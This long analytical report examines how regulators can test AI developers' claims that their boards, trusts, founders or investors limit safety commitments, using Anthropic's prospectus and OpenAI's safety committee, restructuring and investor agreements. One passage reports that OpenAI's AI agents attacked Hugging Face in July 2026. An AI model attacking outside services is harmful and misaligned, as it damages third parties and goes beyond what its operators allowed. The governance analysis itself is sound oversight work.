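"Can overrule" is only a summary. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic refers readers to the sections on its governance structure and capital stock for the rule itself. A counterpart should check those sections and the charter for the exact threshold and whose votes count towards it. It should also check whether the founders and employees can take away all of the trust's powers or only reverse particular decisions, and whether the trustees get a warning in time to respond.

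Whose votes count may matter as much as the threshold. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that changing the trust took two thirds of all general votes and that the founders' 50.1% counted. The other stockholders, with 49.9%, could not change the trust without the founders. The founders would need about a third of the other stockholders' votes, or about 70% of them if the threshold were 85%. If the founders' Class F votes did not count, outside investors might be able to strip the trust of its powers even if every founder objected.

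Companies attach their governing documents and important contracts as exhibits to a registration statement (the filing that contains the prospectus). Rijo counts 33 exhibits in Anthropic's. If the trust agreement is among them, its amendment clause should give the threshold that Anthropic left out in 2023. If it isn't, the counterpart can ask Anthropic for it. A refusal should weigh heavily against any claim that relies on the trust, since the agreement certainly exists and Anthropic has not said that anyone forbids sharing it.

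KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also planned for Class T disappearing. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but they would no longer answer to trustees.

### Three claims Anthropic might make

**"Our investors would block this"** is almost certainly false as a claim about votes. A six-week delay would not normally go to the stockholders, and if some of them forced a vote on it, the founders could defeat them. Investors could not replace the board either, because the trust and the founders together fill every seat. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal, but their Class N shares give them no vote on the subject.

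A claim that investors limit what Anthropic can promise would have been harder to dismiss before the company went public. Investors with preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. loops found that earlier versions of the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters, which were listed in a secret agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust elects. loops thought that another private document, the Investors' Rights Agreement, probably still gave the investors' director some powers in October 2026. Such rights often lapse when a company goes public, so the counterpart should ask whether these did.

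NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to stockholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that, in an early copy of the filing, Anthropic warned of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These statements would make it somewhat harder for Anthropic to tell a regulator a few months later that its investors won't let it make a safety commitment.

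Investors who cannot outvote a company can still punish it by withholding money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which might make Anthropic reluctant to postpone a model it expects to sell well. If that is the real worry, Anthropic should say so, and the counterpart can then ask to see the targets.

**"Our trust would block this."** Accounts of the prospectus don't show that the trust can block a particular decision. NDTV Profit notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive, and according to Libnanews it does not set the company's strategy. It elects and removes directors. If the trustees disliked a concession, they could complain to the directors they had chosen, and then replace them with people who would reverse it. This power over the directors works slowly, and only if the trustees are willing to use it.

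It would also be odd for the trustees to object to a safety measure. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust was meant, for example, to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. The trustees must also consider stockholders' finances, so they might oppose a concession that threatened to ruin the company. Six weeks of outside testing would hardly do that to a company that held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

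Anthropic is more likely to cite the trust as an assurance, telling a government that the trustees would never let it drop a safety promise. This claim fits the trust's purpose much better, but the override weakens it. A government might reasonably feel protected against investor pressure, but much less protected if the founders change their minds. It should also ask who the trustees are, since thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

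**"Our founders cannot do this alone."** This is true of some decisions but not others. Amodei can truthfully say that he does not control the founders' share, because he has one vote in seven. The founders as a group can truthfully say that they cannot choose a majority of the board, and they appear to need the employees to overrule the trust. But four founders can normally decide any ordinary stockholder vote, and most safety measures don't need one. Two founders sit on the board and run the company, and they can probably agree to a delay as ordinary business unless the board has reserved that decision for itself. A developer that says otherwise should be able to produce the resolution or bylaw that prevents its managers from making the decision.

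The founders may also have more influence on the trust's side of the board than the share classes give them. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. Her seat does not let her pick the trust's directors, but it is a reason to ask how the trust finds its candidates.

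thezvi's reading of the prospectus suggests a further check on this claim. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it will slow down its development only if the rest of the industry does too. It may be right that slowing down alone would be useless or harmful. That, however, is an argument about competitors, and no board, trust or investor has to forbid anything for it to hold.

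### What liability adds to a prospectus

A prospectus is better evidence than a company post because misleading statements in it carry a legal penalty, mainly under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from misleading. They usually needn't have read the document, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, whereas someone who sues over a misleading company post generally has to prove intent or recklessness. The company has few defenses other than showing that the buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the loss. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

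The penalty is less severe than it sounds. Damages depend on the fall in the share price, measured from no higher than the $83 offering price. An investor who paid $111.50 on the first morning and later sold at $70 would have lost $41.50 but could claim at most $13. All buyers in the offering together could claim no more than the $81.3 billion they paid. They can claim nothing as long as the shares are worth more than $83. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which may be difficult for anyone who bought on the exchange, because some employees could sell existing shares from the first day.

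Section 11 protects investors, who may want the opposite of what a regulator wants. If Anthropic had exaggerated the trust's independence, investors who learned that the trust was weak might be pleased and the share price might rise, in which case nobody would have a claim. A regulator that had relied on the trust would be worse off, but it could not sue under section 11 because it bought no shares. Anthropic faces much more legal risk if it understates a limit on stockholders than if it overstates one. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it warned that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, in a filing whose risk factors run to about 94 pages. A warning that the trust might put safety before profit is therefore weak evidence that it would.

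The charter creates the trust's voting power, so it normally prevails if the prospectus describes that power differently. That is a good reason to read the charter first and use the prospectus to find out which other documents exist.

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also review a registration statement before it takes effect and may ask a company to support its claims or explain its contracts more fully. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) compares the confidential drafts with the public versions for signs of such requests, though a company may also change its text for other reasons. Changes between drafts in how the trust is described are also a good place to start asking questions about governance. Despite the SEC's review, Anthropic must state on the cover that the agency has not ruled on the document's accuracy and that saying otherwise is a crime.

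Readers also need to know which version of a document they have. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the public filing of October 26 and filled it in a week later, with a total of $895.4 billion. The charter can change too. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it generally has to report a charter amendment within four business days, unless it has already disclosed the amendment to stockholders in the materials for a vote. Before the listing, someone had to order a new copy from Delaware to find out whether the charter had changed.

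Even a complete and accurate prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. thezvi thinks that Anthropic used it to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A regulator that relied on the prospectus alone to judge Anthropic's limits might therefore ask for too little. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Their names and the trust's power to remove its directors are public, but Anthropic did not have to disclose how the two men would vote on a six-week delay.

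## Finding out whether a board uses its power: OpenAI

There is more evidence about how OpenAI's directors use their power than about how Anthropic's do. OpenAI's board once publicly used the strongest power it had, and the chair of its safety committee has testified in court about how often the committee has delayed a model.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four directors made the decision, and they needed no one else's permission. Within three days, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and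 three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Nobody legally overruled the directors, and investors had no vote that could reverse the dismissal. Some investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but a lawsuit would have taken far longer than five days. Employees and investors could not forbid the dismissal, but they could make its consequences severe enough for the board to reverse it. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any employees.

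It is hard to tell how much of this the investors caused. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible, but the employees had their own reasons for making it. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many wanted to keep working for Altman. If the staff had sided with the board, the investors might have had to accept the decision.

When OpenAI claims that its board won't allow something, a regulator should therefore ask whether the board could keep refusing if the staff and investors wanted it. The 2023 revolt makes it somewhat easier to believe a claim that staff and investors would revolt against a concession. But the employees revolted over the loss of their chief executive. Few of them would threaten to resign over six weeks of outside testing, and some would probably welcome it.

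The directors also had trouble finding out what was happening. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the four, later testified that the board had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". A board can have full legal authority over a release and never use it because nobody tells the directors there is a decision to make.

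### The agreements of October 2025

When OpenAI set out to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit as a charity. Each obtained commitments in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's separate statement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lists almost the same main terms. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

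The most useful term for judging a constraint claim requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance its mission against stockholders' interests, so this term is stricter, and OpenAI had to write it into the company's charter.

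Suppose a regulator asks for a six-week delay and OpenAI's board replies that investors would lose too much money. Either the board has considered something that its charter requires it to ignore on safety and security issues, or it has decided that the delay is not such an issue. The regulator can ask which. I expect a well-advised company would give a third answer, that OpenAI cannot pursue its mission without capital, so anything that frightens investors away also harms the mission. The company may sincerely believe this, but it is a claim about how a six-week delay would affect OpenAI's funding, and the company should have figures to support it.

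The power to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board. When the committee began in May 2024, its job was only to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original members, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. He was still a member when Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer, according to OpenAI's announcement. In September 2024 the board set out the committee's authority in a written consent, Kolter became chair, and Altman left.

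Under the 2025 agreements, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. A contract between the nonprofit and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

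OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the written consent of September 2024. The agreement with California describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but people who never saw that practice can't tell from this what the right involves. The written consent covers the company's safety processes for "model development and deployment", so the committee can presumably review how OpenAI trains and tests its models. It is less clear whether the committee can halt a training run or an internal test, because the only halting power the agreement spells out applies to releases.

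The nonprofit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share counts equally and the nonprofit votes against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two thirds. Even if they succeed, the nonprofit picks the replacement. A claim that investors would vote out a board for agreeing to a safety measure is therefore weak, though they might apply pressure in other ways, as in 2023.

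Even so, the nonprofit has a financial interest in the company's success. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

### What the attorneys general get to hear

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can meet members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its rights as a stockholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review any of these steps at the nonprofit's expense. He also receives the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and advance notice of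 any material change to the committee's authority.

These notices all concern changes to who holds the power. Nobody has to notify Bonta when the committee uses its power, or when it reviews a worrying model and decides not to stop it. He could ask at one of the meetings, and the agreement requires OpenAI to keep his office informed about its operations, but he would have to know what to ask about.

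The agreement does better on permanence. OpenAI cannot cancel it without the attorney general's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The consent requirement protects the committee's existence and powers, but not its individual decisions, which the committee can reverse without breaking the agreement.

### Two formal requests for delay

Some of the committee's record became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Kolter testified at the trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him from the transcript as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally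 requested a delay of models". He added that many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model. He said that the company had not pushed back.

This is better evidence than a company announcement, because a witness who lies in court risks prosecution. It also establishes that the committee has acted. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the public still doesn't know when the committee made these requests or why. If both came before October 2025, we can't learn from them how the committee has behaved under the new agreements.

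"Requested" is also an awkward word, because the committee has the authority to require a delay, and a request that the company readily grants may only confirm what it was going to do anyway. A delay counts as a use of power only if managers would not otherwise have chosen it. The lack of pushback is equally consistent with a company that respects its committee and a committee that asks for little.

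The number of delays also means little without the number of reviews. Suppose, with invented rates, that an active committee formally delays one release in ten and a passive committee delays one in fifty. After 20 reviews, an active committee would be about five times as likely as a passive one to have delayed exactly two releases. After 100, a passive committee would be about 170 times as likely as an active one to have done so. The same testimony could therefore be reassuring or rather damning, depending on the number of reviews, which a counterpart could easily ask for.

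Kolter's testimony is probably more useful for rebutting OpenAI's excuses than for supporting its assurances. OpenAI has delayed models at least twice because its committee asked, apparently without resisting. If the company later tells a regulator that its board or investors could never accept a delay, the regulator can ask how long those two delays lasted and what harm they did. If OpenAI accepted a one-month delay without complaint, for example, it would struggle to explain why it could not accept six weeks.

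KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The restructuring and the committee's powers stayed in place. The jury decided only Musk's claims, so its verdict isn't a finding that the committee does its job well. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the evidence. While the trial was still going on, it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of what witnesses and documents were revealing about OpenAI's governance.

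### A critical assessment, and what OpenAI did next

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. Although the group opposed the restructuring and still calls it a major loss for the public, it rated five commitments as met. These included the committee's power to halt releases, for which the group relied on Kolter's testimony. It rated three others as potentially breached.

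The most common rating, given to eight of the 20 promises, was "presumed compliant". For most of these, the group had found no sign of a breach but also no confirmation that OpenAI was complying. The eight include the committee's contractual approval right and the meetings with the attorneys general. Almost a year after OpenAI made its promises, the group, made up of lawyers and policy specialists, had looked hard for evidence and still could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping many of them.

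One of the three critical ratings seems to me weaker than the others. The group suspects a breach of the mission-only rule mainly because OpenAI had serious safety failures. But directors who consider only the mission can still make bad decisions or learn of a problem too late. The failures are some evidence that commercial pressure played a part, but only a record of the directors' reasons could show that it did.

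The criticism of the boards is better supported. When the group wrote, the nonprofit had ten directors, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit's most general power over the company is to remove its directors, so nine of the ten people voting on a removal could be voting about themselves or their closest colleagues. The group also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the two newest, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are both OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported their appointment in July. The company's board decides for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

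Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to make grants, and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the nonprofit isn't expected to run its own laboratory. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and if they have no staff, nearly everything they know about a model comes from the people whose work they are supposed to check.

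OpenAI has published neither minutes nor the number of people who work for the committee. Minutes may contain secrets that would help attackers or competitors, but publishing the number of staff would do no harm, so that omission counts against OpenAI more. The number is probably small or zero.

The group's third complaint is that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The mission-only rule and the committee's approval right both depend on that phrase. If the company reads it narrowly, directors can weigh profits in a decision that most outsiders would consider a safety matter, and the committee may never see that decision. The company's staff may also not know which decisions count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, it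 did not reflect the committee's power to demand more than the procedure requires.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack tested whether the committee gets the information it needs. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

OpenAI soon dealt with one of the group's complaints. The agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) who once led that work at OpenAI. He also joined the SSC, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, accepts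 that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only on its board.

California's text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not have been enough, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. Delaware's summary calls for two directors who are not on the company's board, which Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies. California probably meant the same, but the stricter reading would have separated the boards more.

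Christiano's appointment matters more for the committee than for the board, where the directors with two seats outnumber the others by nine to two. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, so he might plausibly vote to stop a release. He has also publicly staked his reputation on the committee, so people would notice if he resigned. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and it is fair to judge his own committee the same way.

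OpenAI has been less open about the committee's work. Сизов (2026) wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

The company must also publish a report, at least once a year, that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. It does not appear to have published the first one by mid-November 2026, just over a year after the restructuring. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI may argue that the report isn't late. The agreement also doesn't say what the report must contain, so OpenAI could fill it with grants and scientific discoveries and leave out the committee. That is presumably why Not For Private Gain published a list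 of eight topics for the report to cover, starting with the scope of "safety and security".

Meanwhile, regular meetings have not been enough for Bonta. On November 16 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. But OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said that it had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging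 Face Hack* (2026). These accounts could both be true, because a developer can share a great deal of information and still leave out the answers a regulator most wants.

### Records worth asking for

In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require that the committee's decisions be recorded in writing when they are made. Once a model has caused trouble, everyone involved has a reason to remember worrying about it, but a dated request from before the release shows what the committee thought while it could still act.

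| Record | What it would show | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Dated requests for a delay or for more data | How often the committee steps in, and for how long | The number of releases it reviewed, and the release dates planned beforehand |
| Minutes and the papers sent to members | What the committee knew and which reasons it gave | What the company's staff were writing at the same time |
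| Refusals, by the committee or by the company | Who wins when they disagree | Whether the model came out anyway, and in what form |
| Reports of safety incidents | How quickly bad news reaches the committee | The date on which staff first noticed the problem |
| Staff and budget | Whether the committee can check what it is told | Who hires the staff, and who can cut the budget |

A committee known to be strict may rarely have to refuse anything, because managers fix or postpone a model before bringing it to review. Its record would then look much like that of a committee that approves whatever it sees. Records from before the meeting can tell them apart. If managers changed their plans because they expected an objection, there should be drafts and messages discussing it. Kolter's remark that requests for more data often ended up delaying a model suggests that some of the influence of OpenAI's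 committee is informal.

A developer will say that much of this is confidential, and some of it is. But a counterpart doesn't need technical details, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon, so it can ask for a log with those blacked out. The log would still show the date of each request, what the committee asked for, what the company did, and how many days the release moved. OpenAI's log would have at least two entries, and the regulator who wants six weeks could begin by asking for those.

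## Checking a claim about investors

OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. But the company still has to raise money, so it can tell a regulator that investors won't accept a concession. Such a claim is often easier to check than one about a board. Large investors that are themselves listed companies usually tell their own shareholders what they have agreed to. And when a developer does something its investors supposedly would not tolerate, outsiders can often see whether they stop funding it.

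OpenAI's restructuring is the best test so far of a claim about investors. The company first proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, citing what investors needed, but then kept the nonprofit in control.

### What OpenAI said and what investors had signed

OpenAI also set out its first plan in the December 2024 post about investors needing "conventional equity". A public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain describes the result as a typical PBC and an entirely separate nonprofit.

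OpenAI's plan would give investors ordinary shares instead of capped profits and end the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI cited investors' needs in support of the whole plan. It never wrote that investors insisted on ending the nonprofit's control, though a reader could easily have inferred that.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring within two years. Heise's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* adds that they could instead try to negotiate a larger stake for the same money.

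The biggest condition came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of March 31, 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, including money from co-investors. The first payment was $10 billion. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits. OpenAI's waterfall paid investors and employees up to their caps and left the rest to the nonprofit, so the condition concerned who gets the profits. The announcement does not mention the nonprofit's control of the company, although the full agreement may contain terms that the announcement leaves out.

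According to PYMNTS, OpenAI announced the conversion in September 2024 and investors attached their conditions afterwards. The investors may well have demanded these conditions, but OpenAI may also have been happy to accept a deadline, because having $20 billion depend on the restructuring put pressure on the attorneys general. Early drafts of the agreements would show which side proposed the conditions.

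### What investors did when the nonprofit kept control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps.

About a week later, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said "Nothing has really changed," according to NBC DFW. He added that SoftBank had expected something like this and that OpenAI still had to finish restructuring by the end of the year. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports.

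OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after getting Microsoft's consent, which it also needed. SoftBank then made its second payment in full on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors put in $11 billion, more than the $10 billion originally planned. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) reports that two months later SoftBank promised another $30 billion, valuing OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

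Investors did require a restructuring, as claimed. They had made it a condition in signed agreements, and OpenAI stood to lose a great deal of money if the restructuring failed. The suggestion that the nonprofit had to give up control did not hold up, at least for SoftBank, which neither withdrew nor publicly asked for a better price when the nonprofit kept control.

SoftBank's payment in December is weaker evidence than it looks. SoftBank had fixed its price in March, when the deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion, or $300 billion including the new money. By late October the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If later share issues didn't dilute its stake, SoftBank was paying $22.5 billion for shares worth about $37.5 billion, so it had a strong reason to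 pay even if it disliked the nonprofit's control. The promise of February 2026 is better evidence, because SoftBank agreed to a new price when it already knew that the nonprofit would keep control. Even so, it might have paid more for a company without a nonprofit in charge.

Investors also accepted less nonprofit control than OpenAI had before. The old operating agreement required directors to put the mission ahead of profit. Under the May 2025 plan, directors would have balanced the two, and the nonprofit could have hired and fired them. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain called this "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit then had, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. SoftBank still paid after the attorneys general later restored the mission's priority on safety and security issues.

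Goto's remark could mean that SoftBank never minded nonprofit control, or that the control on offer had become too weak for SoftBank to object to. Either way, the first plan took more from the nonprofit than SoftBank required. A counterpart told that investors need a whole package should ask about each part separately.

### OpenAI's defence and the critics' replies

OpenAI gave its fullest defence ten days after deciding to keep the nonprofit in control. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds, and that the investments it did secure depended on changes to its structure. They compared OpenAI with Meta, which planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google, which planned to spend $75 billion. They argued that OpenAI could not pursue its mission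 if far richer companies overtook it.

The lawyers blamed the refusals on the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests." Obsolete summarizes this as investors declining because of the nonprofit governance structure, which is a different claim. A complaint about unfamiliar shares is a reason to give investors ordinary shares, but not a reason to end the nonprofit's control. By then, OpenAI was no longer proposing to end that control.

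Obsolete also argues that the letter contradicts a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since many investors can refuse while the rest offer more than the company wants to raise. But if the round was oversubscribed, the refusals did not stop OpenAI from raising the money, at least in that round. A counterpart could ask how much OpenAI had hoped to raise, how much investors offered, and what reasons those who declined gave in writing.

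The critics disagree somewhat about the profit caps. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Obsolete quotes, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" fundraising. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that the 100-fold cap applied to its first round and that it expected later caps to be lower, so newer investors may have had more reason to object. Obsolete argues that nobody would fight to remove the caps without seeing a real chance of reaching them. This seems right, and it makes it easier to believe that investors demanded the removal, though it doesn't make their demand more attractive to the public.

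Altman also gave employees a reason for dropping the caps that had little to do with investors. He said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. If OpenAI would have dropped the caps for that reason anyway, its investors' demands were not a binding constraint.

Some opponents thought OpenAI should keep the control even if investors would pay a lot to end it. "No sale price can compensate for loss of control," a group that included former employees wrote in April 2025, according to NBC DFW. A regulator can likewise believe that a safety measure would cost a developer some funding and still insist on it.

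The courts have not settled whether OpenAI needed to restructure. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, as Microsoft noted in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

None of this evidence would help OpenAI if it told a regulator that SoftBank forbids a six-week delay. In February 2026, SoftBank promised three payments of $10 billion on planned dates, subject to "customary closing conditions". Such conditions often let an investor refuse to pay if something does serious and lasting damage to the business, which six weeks of testing would hardly do.

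### Whether duties to shareholders forbid costly safety measures

A developer might also make the broader claim that the law obliges its directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. This is mostly wrong, even for an ordinary company with no public benefit purpose.

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. It will not overturn such a decision just because it cost money. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder sued the directors of the Chicago Cubs baseball team for refusing to install lights for night games. He argued that the team was losing money as a result, and that its president cared more about tradition and the neighborhood than about profit. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because he had not alleged fraud, illegality or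 a conflict of interest.

The law does limit directors' discretion. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense that the controlling stockholders of Craigslist, a classified-ads company, had meant to protect its public-service culture whether or not this benefited stockholders. Directors of an ordinary company should therefore be able to connect a safety measure to the company's own long-term interests. That is rarely difficult, because a dangerous model can bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

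Duties to shareholders can even require directors to pay attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint gave reason to think the board had made no effort to monitor food safety. Directors of an AI developer who never asked for reports on dangerous models might face a similar suit, although the court did not tell boards which precautions to take.

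A Delaware PBC has more freedom. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, but gives no formula for doing so. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that reads the test plans, hears what a six-week delay would cost and agrees to wait should easily meet that standard, though one that gave away the company's entire income without discussion might not.

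Section 367 lets shareholders sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of its shares would be worth about $14.6 billion at its February 2026 valuation. SoftBank and the nonprofit both own enough, but most investors do not. Anthropic is listed, so shares worth $2 million would be enough, and many more of its investors could sue. They would still have to show that the board had failed the lenient test in section 365.

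The same rules make PBC status a weak assurance. Directors owe the public no duty under section 365, so someone harmed by an unsafe model could not sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Obsolete reported that, as of mid-2025, no court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission.

The law therefore lets directors accept almost any reasoned safety measure, and requires them to inform themselves and act honestly. Investors can still sell their shares or decline to buy more. A developer that says "our duty to shareholders forbids this" is usually describing that pressure from investors, and the counterpart can ask which investors would apply it and what they have said.

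### When one person holds most of the votes

A claim that shareholders would vote down a safety measure, or remove the directors who agreed to it, fails if one person controls the vote and supports the measure. At Meta, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Someone who owns only Class B shares has a majority of the votes once they own more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, of all the shares. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, and Meta has warned investors in its filings since 2012 that he can decide the outcome of stockholder votes.

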